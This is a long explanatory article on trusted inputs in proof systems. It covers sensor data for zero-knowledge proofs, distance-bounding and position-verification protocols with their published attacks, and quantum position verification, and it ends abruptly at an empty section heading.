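# Trusted inputs: how proof systems can certify facts about the physical world

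## What a proof certifies and where its input comes from

A proof system is a procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The prover supplies evidence, and the verifier checks it and accepts or rejects the claim. Proof systems work on data, so when a claim concerns the physical world (the temperature at an airport, the position of a truck, the contents of a sealed container), a person or instrument must first produce data about it. Trusted inputs are the data that the verifier must accept as true because the proof does not check them.

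Several fields have tried to make trusted inputs harder to falsify. Cryptographers time radio signals to calculate the farthest away a device could be. Programs that run on blockchains, which are ledgers shared by many computers, depend on services called oracles for reports of outside events. Engineers build processors that sign statements about their own software and cameras that sign their pictures, and arms-control inspectors need radiation detectors that both sides can trust. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the difficulty these fields share. A ledger can store what a sensor or a person reports, but there may be no way to tell whether the report is true, because sensors malfunction and people record false information, deliberately or by mistake. The guide adds that digital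 systems in general have this problem.

### Proofs, hashes and signatures

A useful proof system is complete and sound. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier with high probability. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability, however the prover cheats. Some proof systems are also zero knowledge, which means the verifier learns only that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights but should not receive the worker's medical records.

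A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. With a good hash function, nobody can find two different inputs that give the same string, so a person who publishes the hash of a document cannot later swap the document for another. A digital signature ties a message to a key. The holder of a secret signing key computes the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody can produce a valid signature on a new message without the secret key.

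### A claim about the weather

Suppose a farmer's insurance pays out if the temperature at a weather station exceeded 22°C on a certain day. The farmer has to prove this claim to the insurer, so the farmer is the prover and the insurer is the verifier. The station's thermometer takes a reading every minute. At midnight the station computes a hash h of the day's 1,440 readings, signs h and publishes it. The readings go only to the farmer, who wants to keep them private.

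Cryptographers state what the farmer can prove by means of a relation R. ZKProof (2018), a group that works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs, defines a relation as a set of permissible pairs. The first member of a pair, x, is the public input; the second, w, is the witness, which the prover may keep secret. Here x consists of h and the threshold 22, and w is the list of readings:

R(x, w) holds if and only if hash(w) = h and at least one reading in w is above 22.

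The insurer checks the station's signature on h and then checks a zero-knowledge proof that the farmer knows a w for which R(x, w) holds. A day's log is far longer than its hash, so a great many possible logs share each value of h, and some of them contain a reading of 40°C. The insurer therefore learns nothing from the fact that a suitable w exists, but obtaining one is hard. ZKProof (2022) accordingly separates proofs of knowledge from proofs of membership in its community reference, and one of its examples is knowledge of the input to a hash.

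After verifying the proof, the insurer can conclude that the farmer holds a list of numbers, that the station's key signed the hash of that list, and that one of the numbers is greater than 22. The relation R includes no condition on the actual air temperature, so the same list would satisfy it whether the afternoon was warm, somebody held a lighter under the thermometer, or the station's owner typed the numbers in.

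An inequality makes the gap explicit. The insurer pays wrongly only if the proof passes although the farmer knows no suitable log, or if the farmer knows a suitable, duly signed log although the air never rose above 22°C. So

Pr(wrong payment) ≤ ε + δ,

where ε is the soundness error and δ is the probability of a signed but false log. Cryptographers can make ε as small as they like: ZKProof mentions security levels of 128 and 256, and at the lower of these ε is roughly 1 in 2^128. If one log in a thousand contains a false peak, δ is 0.001, and the insurer gains nothing noticeable from moving to the higher level. Nor is δ a fixed error rate, because a farmer with more money at stake will try harder.

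The same limit applies to proofs about computation in general. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) expresses the guarantee of a certified computer as Output = Program(Input), which holds for whatever input is supplied. *Hermes Seal* (2026) describes a working zero-knowledge system that has this limit. The system lets a self-driving car prove facts about the output of its perception software, but it assumes that its inputs are sound and does not ensure that the claimed model ran on real sensor data. The paper leaves that to future work with trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering a computation.

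### Two worlds with the same data

Better mathematics alone will not remove δ, because the verifier can judge a claim only from its view, which is everything that reaches it during a protocol, including the messages, the signatures, the timing of the replies and its own random choices. If a cheating prover with a false claim can produce the same view as an honest prover with a true one, the verifier must accept both equally often. The protocol then cannot be both complete, which requires the verifier to accept the honest prover nearly always, and sound, which requires it to accept the cheating prover nearly never.

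The same problem can arise when the two views are similar but not identical. Let d be the statistical distance between them, which is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability that any given test on the view accepts. The acceptance rates then differ by at most d. An insurer that wants to pay 99% of true claims and no more than 1% of false ones needs d to be at least 0.98.

Chiesa and colleagues use an argument of this kind to prove their main theorem, which concerns claims whose truth depends on an outside source of answers, such as a laboratory or a physician. Suppose a table has 2^m rows, one for each possible molecule, and m columns, one for each laboratory test, where a zero means that the molecule passed. The prover claims to know a molecule that passed every test. A cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that all its entries are zero, and otherwise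 follow the honest procedure. Its messages are then exactly those an honest prover would send if the molecule had passed. To notice the difference, the verifier has to look up real entries in that row, but ordering a test on a molecule requires knowing which molecule it is, so the prover has to reveal the secret. Some claims of this sort therefore have no zero-knowledge proof, even if both parties may compute for much longer than the original task took. The theorem treats test results as independent random bits. Real chemistry is more regular, so special protocols for particular tests remain possible.

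Control engineers make a similar argument. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, modelled power grids and water networks with linear equations and assumed an attacker who knows the whole system. In their model, an attack is undetectable exactly when the readings under attack match those that some normal condition would produce. Three noiseless thermometers in the same air are a simple example. If an attacker falsifies one or two of the readings, the three disagree. If the attacker raises all three by the same amount, to 23°C for instance, comparing them can't reveal the attack, because they would also all read 23°C if the air were really at that temperature. Comparing the readings also can't detect an attacker who heats the air itself.

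A monitor that also uses knowledge of how temperatures change over time detects more. It would flag a jump of five degrees in a minute, but not a heater that somebody turns up to follow the curve of an ordinary afternoon. Injecting a secret test signal works against an attacker who merely replays old recordings, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it does not help against the strongest attackers in their model. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to everything else in both the true world and the false one, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The proof depends on that linearity, so it does not apply to nonlinear systems.

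### What a cheating prover cannot reproduce

Security for a physical claim must come from something in the verifier's view that a cheating prover cannot imitate. It may be a secret, such as a key sealed inside the thermometer; a physical limit, such as the speed of light, which no reply can exceed; or an honest witness, such as a second station that the farmer cannot reach or an inspector who was there.

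*Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014) uses temperature as its first example of a physical claim to prove over a digital line. In the classical solution, the verifier places a tamper-resistant box on the prover's premises, and the box takes its own measurements and authenticates them with the verifier's key, which is stored inside. To avoid relying on the key and the tamper resistance, Rührmair proposed a chip whose responses to electrical challenges depend on its temperature and on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can copy. The verifier first brings the chip to each temperature level, records its responses to many random challenges, and keeps the list private, then gives the chip to the prover. When the prover claims a temperature T, the verifier sends challenges recorded at T, accepts only if all the responses match, and deletes the used entries. The list grows with the number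 of levels. With 60 levels and 50 challenges per proof, one proof a day for a year requires about 1.1 million entries.

According to Rührmair, a match proves only that this particular chip was at temperature T at certain moments during the exchange. It proves the chip's location only if nothing except the messages passes in or out of the prover's premises. Our farmer could, for example, take the chip into a warm kitchen. The 2014 paper argued from established technology, without full experiments. *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) then addressed how to implement the proofs physically.

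### Four points of failure

The kitchen and a hair dryer near the weather station are both examples of failures in the sensor's surroundings. The thermometer is intact, its reading is correct for the air that reaches it, and the key signs that reading properly. Security engineers call it spoofing when an attacker manipulates what the sensor measures rather than the sensor itself. A stronger signature would not help, because everything the signature covers is correct. A fence or a guard might help, as might a neighbouring station too far away for the same hair dryer to affect.

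The sensing element can also be at fault. A thermometer that has drifted up by two degrees since its last calibration gives 22.3°C for air at 20.3°C, and so does one that somebody has deliberately altered to read two degrees high. The insurer cannot tell from the signed log alone whether the air was warm or the thermometer was wrong. Hayashi, Asano and colleagues similarly note in *Signature for Objects* that a signature on data extracted from a physical object does not rule out that somebody has tampered with the object or replaced it with a clever counterfeit.

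A small computer behind the sensing element turns a voltage into a number and signs it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a reading of 22.3 without a thermometer, and anyone who replaces the software can make the device add three degrees before it signs. Remote attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and software, helps defend the device but does not stop someone from heating the sensor with a hair dryer. Rührmair quotes the cryptographer Ron Rivest on the weakness of defences that rely on a stored key: "calling a key 'secret' does not make it so".

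That leaves the reporting channel between the station and the insurer. Anyone along the way can alter an unsigned reading. A signature prevents alteration, but the farmer could still send last week's log, or the log of a station further south, unless the signature also covers the date and the station's name. Omission is harder to deal with. If the insurer ran the station, it could delete the log of a hot day, and the missing log would look the same as one lost to a failed connection.

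An attacker needs very different equipment at each of these four points. Tampering with the surroundings takes a ladder and a hair dryer, while extracting the key may take a well-equipped laboratory, so a station with a well-protected key but no fence is still easy to attack.

### Proofs attached to the output of AI systems

The question of inputs has become more pressing as AI systems take over the laborious work of writing formal proofs. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose what they call proof-carrying output, in which an AI system returns each answer with a proof that a program can check. They extend proof-carrying code, a 1997 scheme in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it meets the recipient's safety policy. In the new scheme, a named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can decide,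 and an input x and an output y comply with the rule if φ(x, y) = 1. Independent software checks the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user enters a cryptographic commitment to the query, rule, output, proof, time and checker version in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The user reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax computation, rules that self-driving cars must obey, and the transparency of recommendations. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) contains a parallel proposal, with a short cryptographic certificate for each action that an AI agent proposes.

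The inputs in Avni and colleagues' scheme are signed documents and multiple-choice selections. They place "input authenticity" outside its scope, along with whether the rule itself is correct. That is a reasonable scope for a paper, but it leaves out a great deal. If the insurer's AI system applies the rule "pay if the signed log contains a reading above 22", the farmer can use a hair dryer to push the reading above 22, and the payment will comply with the rule and be recorded correctly in the ledger. The record may be useful to a court because it establishes which log the insurer relied on and when, but the farmer still has the money.

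In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) state the missing premises. In their system, an AI agent must attach to every action a proof that the action keeps the clauses of a contract, and a program checks the proof before the action runs. They prove that the clauses hold in the system's recorded state for any agent, including a malicious one. Extending this result to the world requires two further assumptions. Fidelity means that the record continues to describe the world accurately as events occur. Adequacy means that any world that fits a compliant record is safe in the sense the parties intended. For the farmer, fidelity requires that the logged 22.3°C match the actual air temperature, and adequacy requires that a hot day at the station be the misfortune the policy was meant to cover.

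Fidelity depends on how the parties word the record, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out with a hotel booking. After a cancellation, it is still true that a service reported the booking as confirmed at two o'clock, but no longer true that the booking is confirmed. Similarly, "the station signed 22.3 at two o'clock" is still true if someone heated the sensor with a hair dryer, but "the air was at 22.3°C" is not. The parties can also remove the gap between record and fact by agreeing on what counts as the truth. The contracts in this system may appoint an expert to decide it, for instance a fixed AI model with a fixed prompt. An insurance policy that pays on the published reading, whatever the weather, does much the same. This makes the claim easy to prove but gives the farmer a reason to heat the sensor.

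Some critics think these limits are a reason not to spend much effort on proofs. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that proving safety relative to a model of the world only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model fits the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that sufficiently accurate data about initial conditions are very hard to obtain. Whether moving the problem is progress depends on what must still be shown or trusted. In the contract system, once the system has isolated the agent, the assumptions about tools and records do not refer to it, so people can check them once and keep the result when they change the agent. Chiesa and colleagues show that if the laboratory signs each of its answers, zero-knowledge proofs become possible again for every claim of the kind they study, given standard hash functions. The verifier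 must then trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to guard its key. An independent laboratory may well deserve that trust, but a thermometer that the farmer built and installed would not. For that case, Rührmair offers only a theoretical sketch of a proof that works with objects the prover made.

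## Proving distance and position with classical signals

A signed temperature log shows which thermometer took the readings, but not where it was. A farmer who wants higher readings could move the thermometer to a warmer valley. To check how far away a device could be, a verifier can send it a radio message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the device's distance. This method is called a distance-bounding protocol.

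Cryptographers developed such protocols to stop relay attacks, in which an attacker makes a distant honest device seem near by passing messages between it and a verifier. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine, 2014) traces the attack to a 1976 puzzle about a little girl who plays postal chess against two grandmasters. She copies each grandmaster's moves to the other, so she either wins one game or draws both. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a similar trick with contactless cards. For example, one attacker holds a small radio near the card reader at a locked door, while another holds one beside somebody whose card opens the door. The radios forward everything the reader and card transmit. Every message the reader receives is genuine, so checking keys and signatures can't reveal that the card is far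 away.

### Timing a reply

Let t be the time between sending a challenge and receiving the reply, and let t_proc be the shortest time in which the prover could process the challenge. The signal spends at most t − t_proc in the air and covers the distance d twice, so

d ≤ c(t − t_proc)/2,

where c is the speed of light. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in t or t_proc changes the limit by 15 cm. If a reply arrives after 100 nanoseconds and processing takes at least 20, the prover is at most 12 metres away.

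The verifier can measure t but usually has to take t_proc on trust. If a card needs a millisecond to compute a cryptographic answer, light could travel 150 km and back in that time, so an attacker who makes the card run 1% faster can hide about 1.5 km of distance. The standard for ordinary contactless cards lets a card extend the reader's waiting time to almost five seconds, long enough for a radio signal to reach the Moon and return. Distance-bounding protocols therefore do the slow cryptography before or after the timed part, so that the prover only has to return a single bit while being timed.

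Sound is easier to time than radio because it is about a million times slower, and in one proposed protocol the prover returns the challenge by ultrasound. Hancke and Kuhn object that attackers can relay the message by radio, which travels faster than sound. They also reject signal strength as a measure of distance, since an attacker can transmit with more power. Measuring distance precisely by radio requires a wide channel, because a channel of bandwidth B resolves distances of roughly c/B, where c is the speed of light, or about a kilometre for the 300 kHz channel of an ordinary contactless card. Hancke and Kuhn propose ultra-wideband radio instead, which uses very short pulses.

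### Commitment, rapid exchange and final check

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, described the first protocol that times single bits, which they had presented at a conference in 1993. The version for provers that might cheat works as follows:

1. The prover picks n random bits M₁, …, Mₙ and commits to them by sending the verifier a hash.
2. The verifier sends a random bit Cᵢ. The prover immediately returns Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. They repeat this n times.
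3. The verifier times every round and rejects the prover if a reply comes too late.
4. The prover reveals the bits M₁, …, Mₙ and signs all the challenges and replies. The verifier checks them against the hash, its own records and the signature.

In distance fraud, a dishonest prover acts alone and pretends to be closer than it is. To gain time, it must send Rᵢ before Cᵢ arrives, so each response is right only half the time. The commitment prevents it from choosing Mᵢ afterwards to make Rᵢ correct. Mafia fraud is a relay attack on an unwitting, honest prover. The attacker can send the prover guessed challenges early, but the prover will later sign those guesses, and the signature fails unless every guess was right. Both attacks succeed with probability (1/2)ⁿ.

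The final signature is a burden on a cheap card without a battery, and Hancke and Kuhn designed a protocol that doesn't need it. Their card and reader share a secret key. The reader sends a number it has never used before, and both sides put this number and the key into a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They split the output into two lists of n bits. In each timed round, the reader sends a random bit that selects one of the lists. The card returns the next bit of that list and erases the corresponding bit of the other. The card doesn't have to sign anything afterward because the correct replies already depend on the key.

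The price is that guessing becomes easier. An attacker can again question the card early with a guessed challenge. If the guess is right, the attacker holds the correct reply. If it is wrong, the card has erased the bit that the reader will ask for, and the attacker must guess the reply. The chance of surviving a round is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Over 64 rounds, this gives (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million. A card that commits distance fraud has the same odds. It knows both lists, so it can safely reply early when their bits agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise it has to guess. Brands and Chaum's protocol reaches this level of security in 27 rounds.

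Both figures assume a perfect radio channel. If noise flips one reply in a hundred, an honest card fails a strict 64-round check almost half the time. Hancke and Kuhn therefore let the reader accept a card that gets at least k of the n replies right. With k = 60, fewer than one honest card in 2,000 fails, but an attacker's chance of passing rises from one in 100 million to about one in 10,000. Adding rounds can bring the attacker's chance back down.

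A malicious prover's odds also depend on the timing of individual bits. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) showed that such a prover could defeat several published protocols by guessing some reply bits and sending them early. It also found that channels not built for minimal delay put security at risk. Engineers still have to solve this problem when they add distance bounding to everyday radio standards. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (Jangid, Engelmann and Lin, 2026) proposes distance bounding for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices that reconnect, because a relay can otherwise reveal whether a phone belongs to a particular household. The proposed design reconnects devices in 80 to 125 milliseconds, if engineers can make the distance check fast enough.

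### An accomplice near the verifier

In terrorist fraud, a distant prover deliberately helps an accomplice who is close to the verifier. Hancke and Kuhn assume this does not happen, and their protocol would not prevent it. The prover could compute the two lists for one session and send them to the accomplice, who would then answer every challenge correctly and on time. The accomplice would not learn the key, so they would need the prover's help again for the next session.

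*Automatic analysis of distance bounding protocols* (Malladi, Bruhadeshwar and Kothapalli, 2010) includes the more drastic case in which the prover hands over its secret keys. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues wrote in 2014 that terrorist fraud had no solution. No protocol can prevent the fraud if the accomplice has the keys, because the accomplice can then do everything the prover can. The insurer is likely to face this case, since the farmer is the one with a reason to cheat and a neighbour with a radio would be a willing accomplice.

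### Several verifiers

One distance limit puts the prover somewhere inside a sphere around the verifier. To check an exact position P, the insurer needs several verifiers around it, at least three on a flat field or four in space. A lone prover can't fake a position inside the triangle or tetrahedron they form, because any location other than P is farther from at least one verifier, and replies to that verifier would arrive late. The prover can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't speed them up to seem closer.

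However, several colluding provers can cheat. In *Position Based Cryptography*, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved that no protocol can verify a position securely in the standard model. In their model, the verifiers have synchronized clocks and a private channel among themselves, and can use any number of rounds. The prover has no secret and is identified only by its position. The colluders may stand anywhere except at P and can communicate privately at the speed of light.

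The proof is an attack that works on every protocol, and it is easiest to follow on a straight road. Verifier V₁ stands 300 metres to the left of P, and verifier V₂ stands somewhere to the right. Colluder A₁ waits 30 metres to the left of P, and colluder A₂ waits 30 metres to the right. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds.

V₁ sends a challenge at time 0. An honest prover at P would receive it at 1,000 nanoseconds and reply at once, and the reply would reach V₁ at 2,000. The challenge passes A₁ at 900. A₁ forwards it to A₂, who is 60 metres away and receives it at 1,100. A₁ also keeps a copy but waits until 1,100 before using it. The colluders handle challenges from V₂ the same way, in the opposite direction. Each colluder therefore sees everything an honest prover would see, 100 nanoseconds late.

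Both colluders run the honest prover's program on these messages. If the program makes random choices, they agree on the random bits beforehand. A₁ sends its reply to V₁ at 1,100 nanoseconds, 100 nanoseconds later than the honest prover would. But A₁ is 100 nanoseconds closer to V₁, so the reply still arrives at 2,000 nanoseconds. A₂ answers V₂ in the same way, so both verifiers receive the right replies at the right times.

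In three dimensions, Chandran and colleagues draw a sphere of radius r around P, small enough to leave all the verifiers outside. They put a colluder wherever a straight line from a verifier to P crosses the sphere. A colluder who receives a message waits for 2r/c minus the travel time to each other colluder before forwarding it to that colluder, so that the others all receive it at the same moment. The wait is never negative, because two points on the sphere are at most 2r apart.

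The attack follows from the rule that a verifier cannot distinguish two worlds that give it the same view. Assuming that the colluders have limited computing power doesn't help, because they don't have to break any code and need only as much computing power as an honest prover. Adding verifiers doesn't help much either, since the colluders need at most one more device for each new verifier. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017), in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*, regard a limit on the number of devices as unrealistic because wireless devices are small and cheap. Earlier researchers had proposed using verifiers whose positions the attackers do not know, but Chandran and colleagues describe attacks on those schemes too, in settings where a prover learns whether it has passed.

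### A secret that exists in one place

The attack requires every colluder to run the honest prover's program. Chandran and colleagues note that verifiers can prevent this by giving each future prover a tamper-proof, unclonable device that contains a secret. Only that device can then produce a correct reply. If the device is at A₁, then A₂ can only forward V₂'s challenges to it and return its replies, which arrive late. If the verifiers challenge the device simultaneously, it can meet every deadline only at P. Separate checks, one after another, would be weaker because somebody could carry the device from one verifier to the next.

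If anyone copies the key into a second device, the attack works again. A₁ and A₂ can each hold a copy and run the whole program, so the proof applies as before. The device therefore has to protect its key from its own holder, who may want to help the colluders. This position check is only as secure as that protection, and laboratories have extracted keys from devices that were supposed to guard them.

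### More data than anyone can store

Chandran and colleagues also looked for a way to check positions without any secret. They used what the full version of their paper calls the bounded-retrieval model, in which verifiers broadcast so much random data so quickly that the colluders can keep only a fraction of it.

On the straight road, V₁ broadcasts a very long random string X and V₂ sends a short key K, timed so that the two signals meet at P. In the simplest version, K is a list of places in X. The prover reads the bits at those places as X passes and immediately sends them to V₁. The colluder A₁ sees X before K arrives, so A₁ has to decide which bits to keep without knowing which will be needed. A₂ receives K early but sees X too late to answer V₁ in time.

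Suppose the colluders keep half of X. For each bit on the list, they either have it or guess it, so they are right with probability 3/4. If the list has 100 entries, they succeed about once in three trillion attempts. Chandran and colleagues prove that their chance of success stays negligible whatever the colluders store, as long as the total stays within the limit. In three dimensions, the protocol uses four verifiers and three long strings. The prover uses the first key to read the first string, which gives the key for the next string, and so on. The verifiers can't store the strings either, so they choose the keys in advance and broadcast corrections that lead an honest prover to the expected answer.

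This security depends on a physical limit that is hard to check. In the road example, A₁ has to hold X for only 200 nanoseconds until K arrives. Two facing mirrors could do that without a memory chip by bouncing the signal between them. The model excludes this by counting whatever colluders forward to each other as storage. Unruh (2014) objects in *Quantum position verification* that this limit may be hard to ensure in practice, because a mirror might forward the whole message.

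Brody and colleagues pointed out a further restriction in the proof. A colluder who receives several strings at once may store information about each of them, but not information that depends on several of them together. They show that lifting this restriction is difficult, because a one-round protocol that is secure without it, and in which the prover reads only small parts of the strings, would settle a long-standing open problem about how much several parties must communicate to compute something jointly. They offer two ways around this, either treating a hash function as if it were perfectly random or making the prover read all the broadcast data. Both still need the limit on storage.

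In *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, three of whom had written the 2009 paper, consider the bounded-retrieval setting relatively hard to justify in practice. They turn instead to quantum messages, which nobody can copy.

### Attacks on commercial ranging chips

Many phones, tags and cars now measure distance with ultra-wideband radio. Phones and tags use it mainly to locate belongings and nearby devices, while carmakers use it in keyless entry systems to stop the relay attacks thieves have used on cars. This task is easier than position verification because the two devices share a key and the attacker wants to make an honest phone or car key seem closer than it is. *UWB Secure Ranging* (Mandyam, Luo and Perraud, 2022), a paper from the industry consortium FiRa, defines secure ranging as including protection against such "distance shortening" attacks.

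The 2020 radio standard IEEE 802.15.4z adds 4,096 pseudorandom bits to each ranging message. Only the two devices can compute these bits, so an attacker cannot send them early. Each pulse lasts about two nanoseconds, so even an attacker who could advance every pulse by its full length would shorten the measured distance by less than 60 cm.

In the version of the standard that phones use, however, the pulses are too weak and too close together for the receiver to read individually in most surroundings. The receiver instead compares the whole signal with the expected sequence and looks for peaks in similarity. An echo from a wall can be stronger than the direct signal, so the receiver also searches for a smaller peak just before the largest one and treats it as the true arrival. In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021) exploited this search without knowing the keys or the sequence.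 They transmitted their own signal over the genuine one and varied its power from one part of the message to the next, which sometimes made the receiver find a false early peak.

Leu and colleagues used a 65-dollar device to make a distance of 12 metres read as 0. The attack worked between pairs of Apple chips and between Apple chips and chips from NXP and Qorvo, and succeeded in at most 4% of attempts. That is about 40,000 times the false acceptance rate they give as typical for a gate, which is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For mobile payments, they give one in 2⁴⁸. If a car unlocks after a single short reading and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times at the 4% rate has an 87% chance of getting in.

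A car that required several short readings in a row would be much safer. If the attempts were independent, requiring five would bring the attacker's chance of success below one in a million. But they may not be independent, and the car has less than a second to decide before the delay annoys its owner. The manufacturers keep their algorithms secret, so Leu and colleagues could not determine whether other settings would resist the attack. *Attacking Ultra-Wideband*, a 2023 talk at the TROOPERS security conference, also reported distance reductions of up to 12 metres, with a very low success rate on every phone tested. According to the speakers, a correctly built end system can detect the attack.

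*Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun, 2023) presents an attack that does not depend on luck. In single-sided ranging, one device sends a message, the other replies after a fixed wait, and the first subtracts that wait from the round-trip time to calculate the distance. Cheap clocks run at slightly different speeds, so the first device estimates the other's clock speed from the radio frequency of the reply and corrects the wait to match. The attacker replays the reply at a slightly lower frequency. This makes the other clock seem slow, so the first device overestimates the wait and subtracts too much. If the wait is one millisecond and the clock seems slower by 40 parts in a million, the measured distance shrinks by 6 metres.

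Anliker and colleagues made a distance of 10 metres measure as 0 on commercial chips. In theory the attack works in every round, and the attacker can choose the false distance within certain limits. The secret bit sequence does not prevent the attack, because the attacker leaves it unchanged. The phones and tags they examined, including an iPhone 11 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S10, use double-sided ranging by default. This method sends an additional message and does not need the clock correction, so the attack does not affect it. Another attack does affect double-sided ranging, but its effect is negligible under the 2020 standard. Under the 2023 draft of the next standard, Anliker and colleagues calculated that this second attack could shorten the measured distance by more than 90 metres, and they proposed a countermeasure.

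The inequality d ≤ c(t − t_proc)/2 held in all of these attacks, because none of the attackers beat the speed of light. Leu and colleagues gave the receiver a false value of t, and Anliker and colleagues gave it a false value of t_proc. A chip's measurement of its own timing is therefore also a trusted input. The odds of one in 100 million in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol apply only to attackers who have to guess bits.

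### What a timely reply proves

A fast reply proves that something able to answer the challenge is near. Timing cannot prove that a device is far away, because anyone who can delay a signal can make a near device seem far. The insurer could use timing to check that the thermometer is still in the field, but not to check that the farmer's spare thermometer has left it.

The reply also doesn't identify the device that sent it, since a radio with a copied key would pass as easily as the thermometer. Brody and colleagues warn that even when the right device is in the right place, a position check alone does not guarantee that later messages come from it, because an attacker may sit between the device and the verifiers. Chandran and colleagues therefore designed a further protocol in which the verifiers and the device at P agree on a secret key, which they can use to authenticate later messages.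 With such a key, the insurer could know that tonight's log came from a device on the right post. The temperatures in the log could still be wrong, because the farmer could heat the thermometer with a hair dryer without delaying its replies.

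## Quantum position verification in theory and in the laboratory

The attack on classical position checks requires each colluder to keep one copy of a challenge and forward another. Quantum messages might prevent this, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

The simplest quantum message is a qubit, a system that gives one bit when measured. A photon can serve as a qubit if the sender encodes the bit in its polarization, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. In the upright basis, a polarization of 0° stands for the bit 0 and 90° for 1. In the diagonal basis, 45° stands for 0 and 135° for 1. Measuring in the sender's basis gives the right bit, while measuring in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original polarization, so the receiver can't try again. The receiver can't get around this by copying the photon first, because by the no-cloning theorem,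 no device can turn one photon of unknown polarization into two perfect copies.

### One photon and its basis

Buhrman and colleagues describe a simple protocol for provers on a line, such as the straight road with verifiers V₁ and V₂ on either side of the position P. The verifiers secretly agree on a random bit x and a random basis. V₁ sends a photon that encodes x in that basis, and V₂ sends the name of the basis. Both messages reach P at 1,000 nanoseconds. The prover measures the photon and immediately sends x to both verifiers.

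Suppose colluders A₁ and A₂ again stand 30 metres to the left and right of P. The photon reaches A₁ and the basis reaches A₂ at 900 nanoseconds. A message between the colluders takes 200 nanoseconds, and both must reply by 1,100. If A₁ keeps the photon until the basis arrives at 1,100, A₁ can answer V₁ on time, but A₂ will not learn x until 1,300. If A₁ forwards the photon instead, A₂ can answer on time but A₁ can't. To satisfy both verifiers, A₁ would have to both keep the photon and forward it.

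The colluders can still guess. A₁ can measure the photon at once at 22.5°, halfway between the two polarizations that stand for 0, and send the result to A₂. Whichever basis the verifiers chose, the result is right with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.85. Buhrman and colleagues proved that colluders who share no entanglement (explained below) succeed in a round with probability at most about 0.89. Tomamichel and colleagues later lowered this limit to 0.85, according to a comparison in *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026). The halfway measurement is therefore the best possible attack without entanglement. It succeeds in all of 100 rounds about once in 7.5 million attempts.

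Colluders can also exploit lost photons. A₁ can measure in a random basis, and both colluders can report a lost photon whenever that basis is wrong. They then report half the photons as lost and answer correctly for the rest. The verifiers can't distinguish this from an honest prover who loses half the photons, so this protocol works only if the prover's losses stay below 50%.

### Breaking the protocol with teleportation

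Two photons can be entangled, which means that their measurement results are linked more closely than any prior arrangement could explain. In the simplest case, each result is random, but the two always agree if both photons are measured in the same basis, however far apart they are. Entanglement alone cannot carry a message, but colluders can use it in quantum teleportation, which moves the state of a qubit without sending the qubit.

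If A₁ and A₂ each hold one photon of an entangled pair before the round begins, they can break the protocol as follows:

1. At 900 nanoseconds, A₁ measures the incoming photon together with A₁'s half of the pair. This puts A₂'s half into the state of the incoming photon, except for one of four possible changes. A₁'s result, which is two bits long, identifies the change.
2. Also at 900 nanoseconds, A₂ learns the basis and measures the other half in it. Depending on the change, the result is either x or the opposite bit.
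3. The colluders send each other their results and the basis. At 1,100 nanoseconds, both know whether to flip A₂'s bit, and both send x on time.

This attack works in every round and uses up one entangled pair each time. More complicated protocols may require the prover to perform an operation after which flipping a bit no longer corrects the change caused by teleportation. Buhrman and colleagues proved that colluders can break these protocols too, by teleporting the quantum states back and forth many times without waiting for each other's results and then exchanging a single round of classical messages.

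In Buhrman and colleagues' version of the general attack, the entanglement needed grows doubly exponentially with the size of the quantum messages. Beigi and König later reduced this to exponential growth. The theorem therefore rules out a protocol that is secure against every attacker, but it still allows one that would take too much entanglement to break in practice. Assuming that colluders share no entanglement at all is much less satisfactory, and Buhrman and colleagues themselves call that model "somewhat unrealistic and artificial".

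Quantum messages don't automatically improve simpler timing protocols either. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (Bogner, Abidin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a published protocol in which a single verifier shares a key with the prover and they exchange qubits instead of bits. A relay attacker survives each round with probability 7/8, compared with 3/4 in Hancke and Kuhn's classical protocol, so the quantum protocol needs 416 rounds to match the security of 193 classical rounds. The quantum protocol also fails against terrorist fraud.

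### Making the attack expensive

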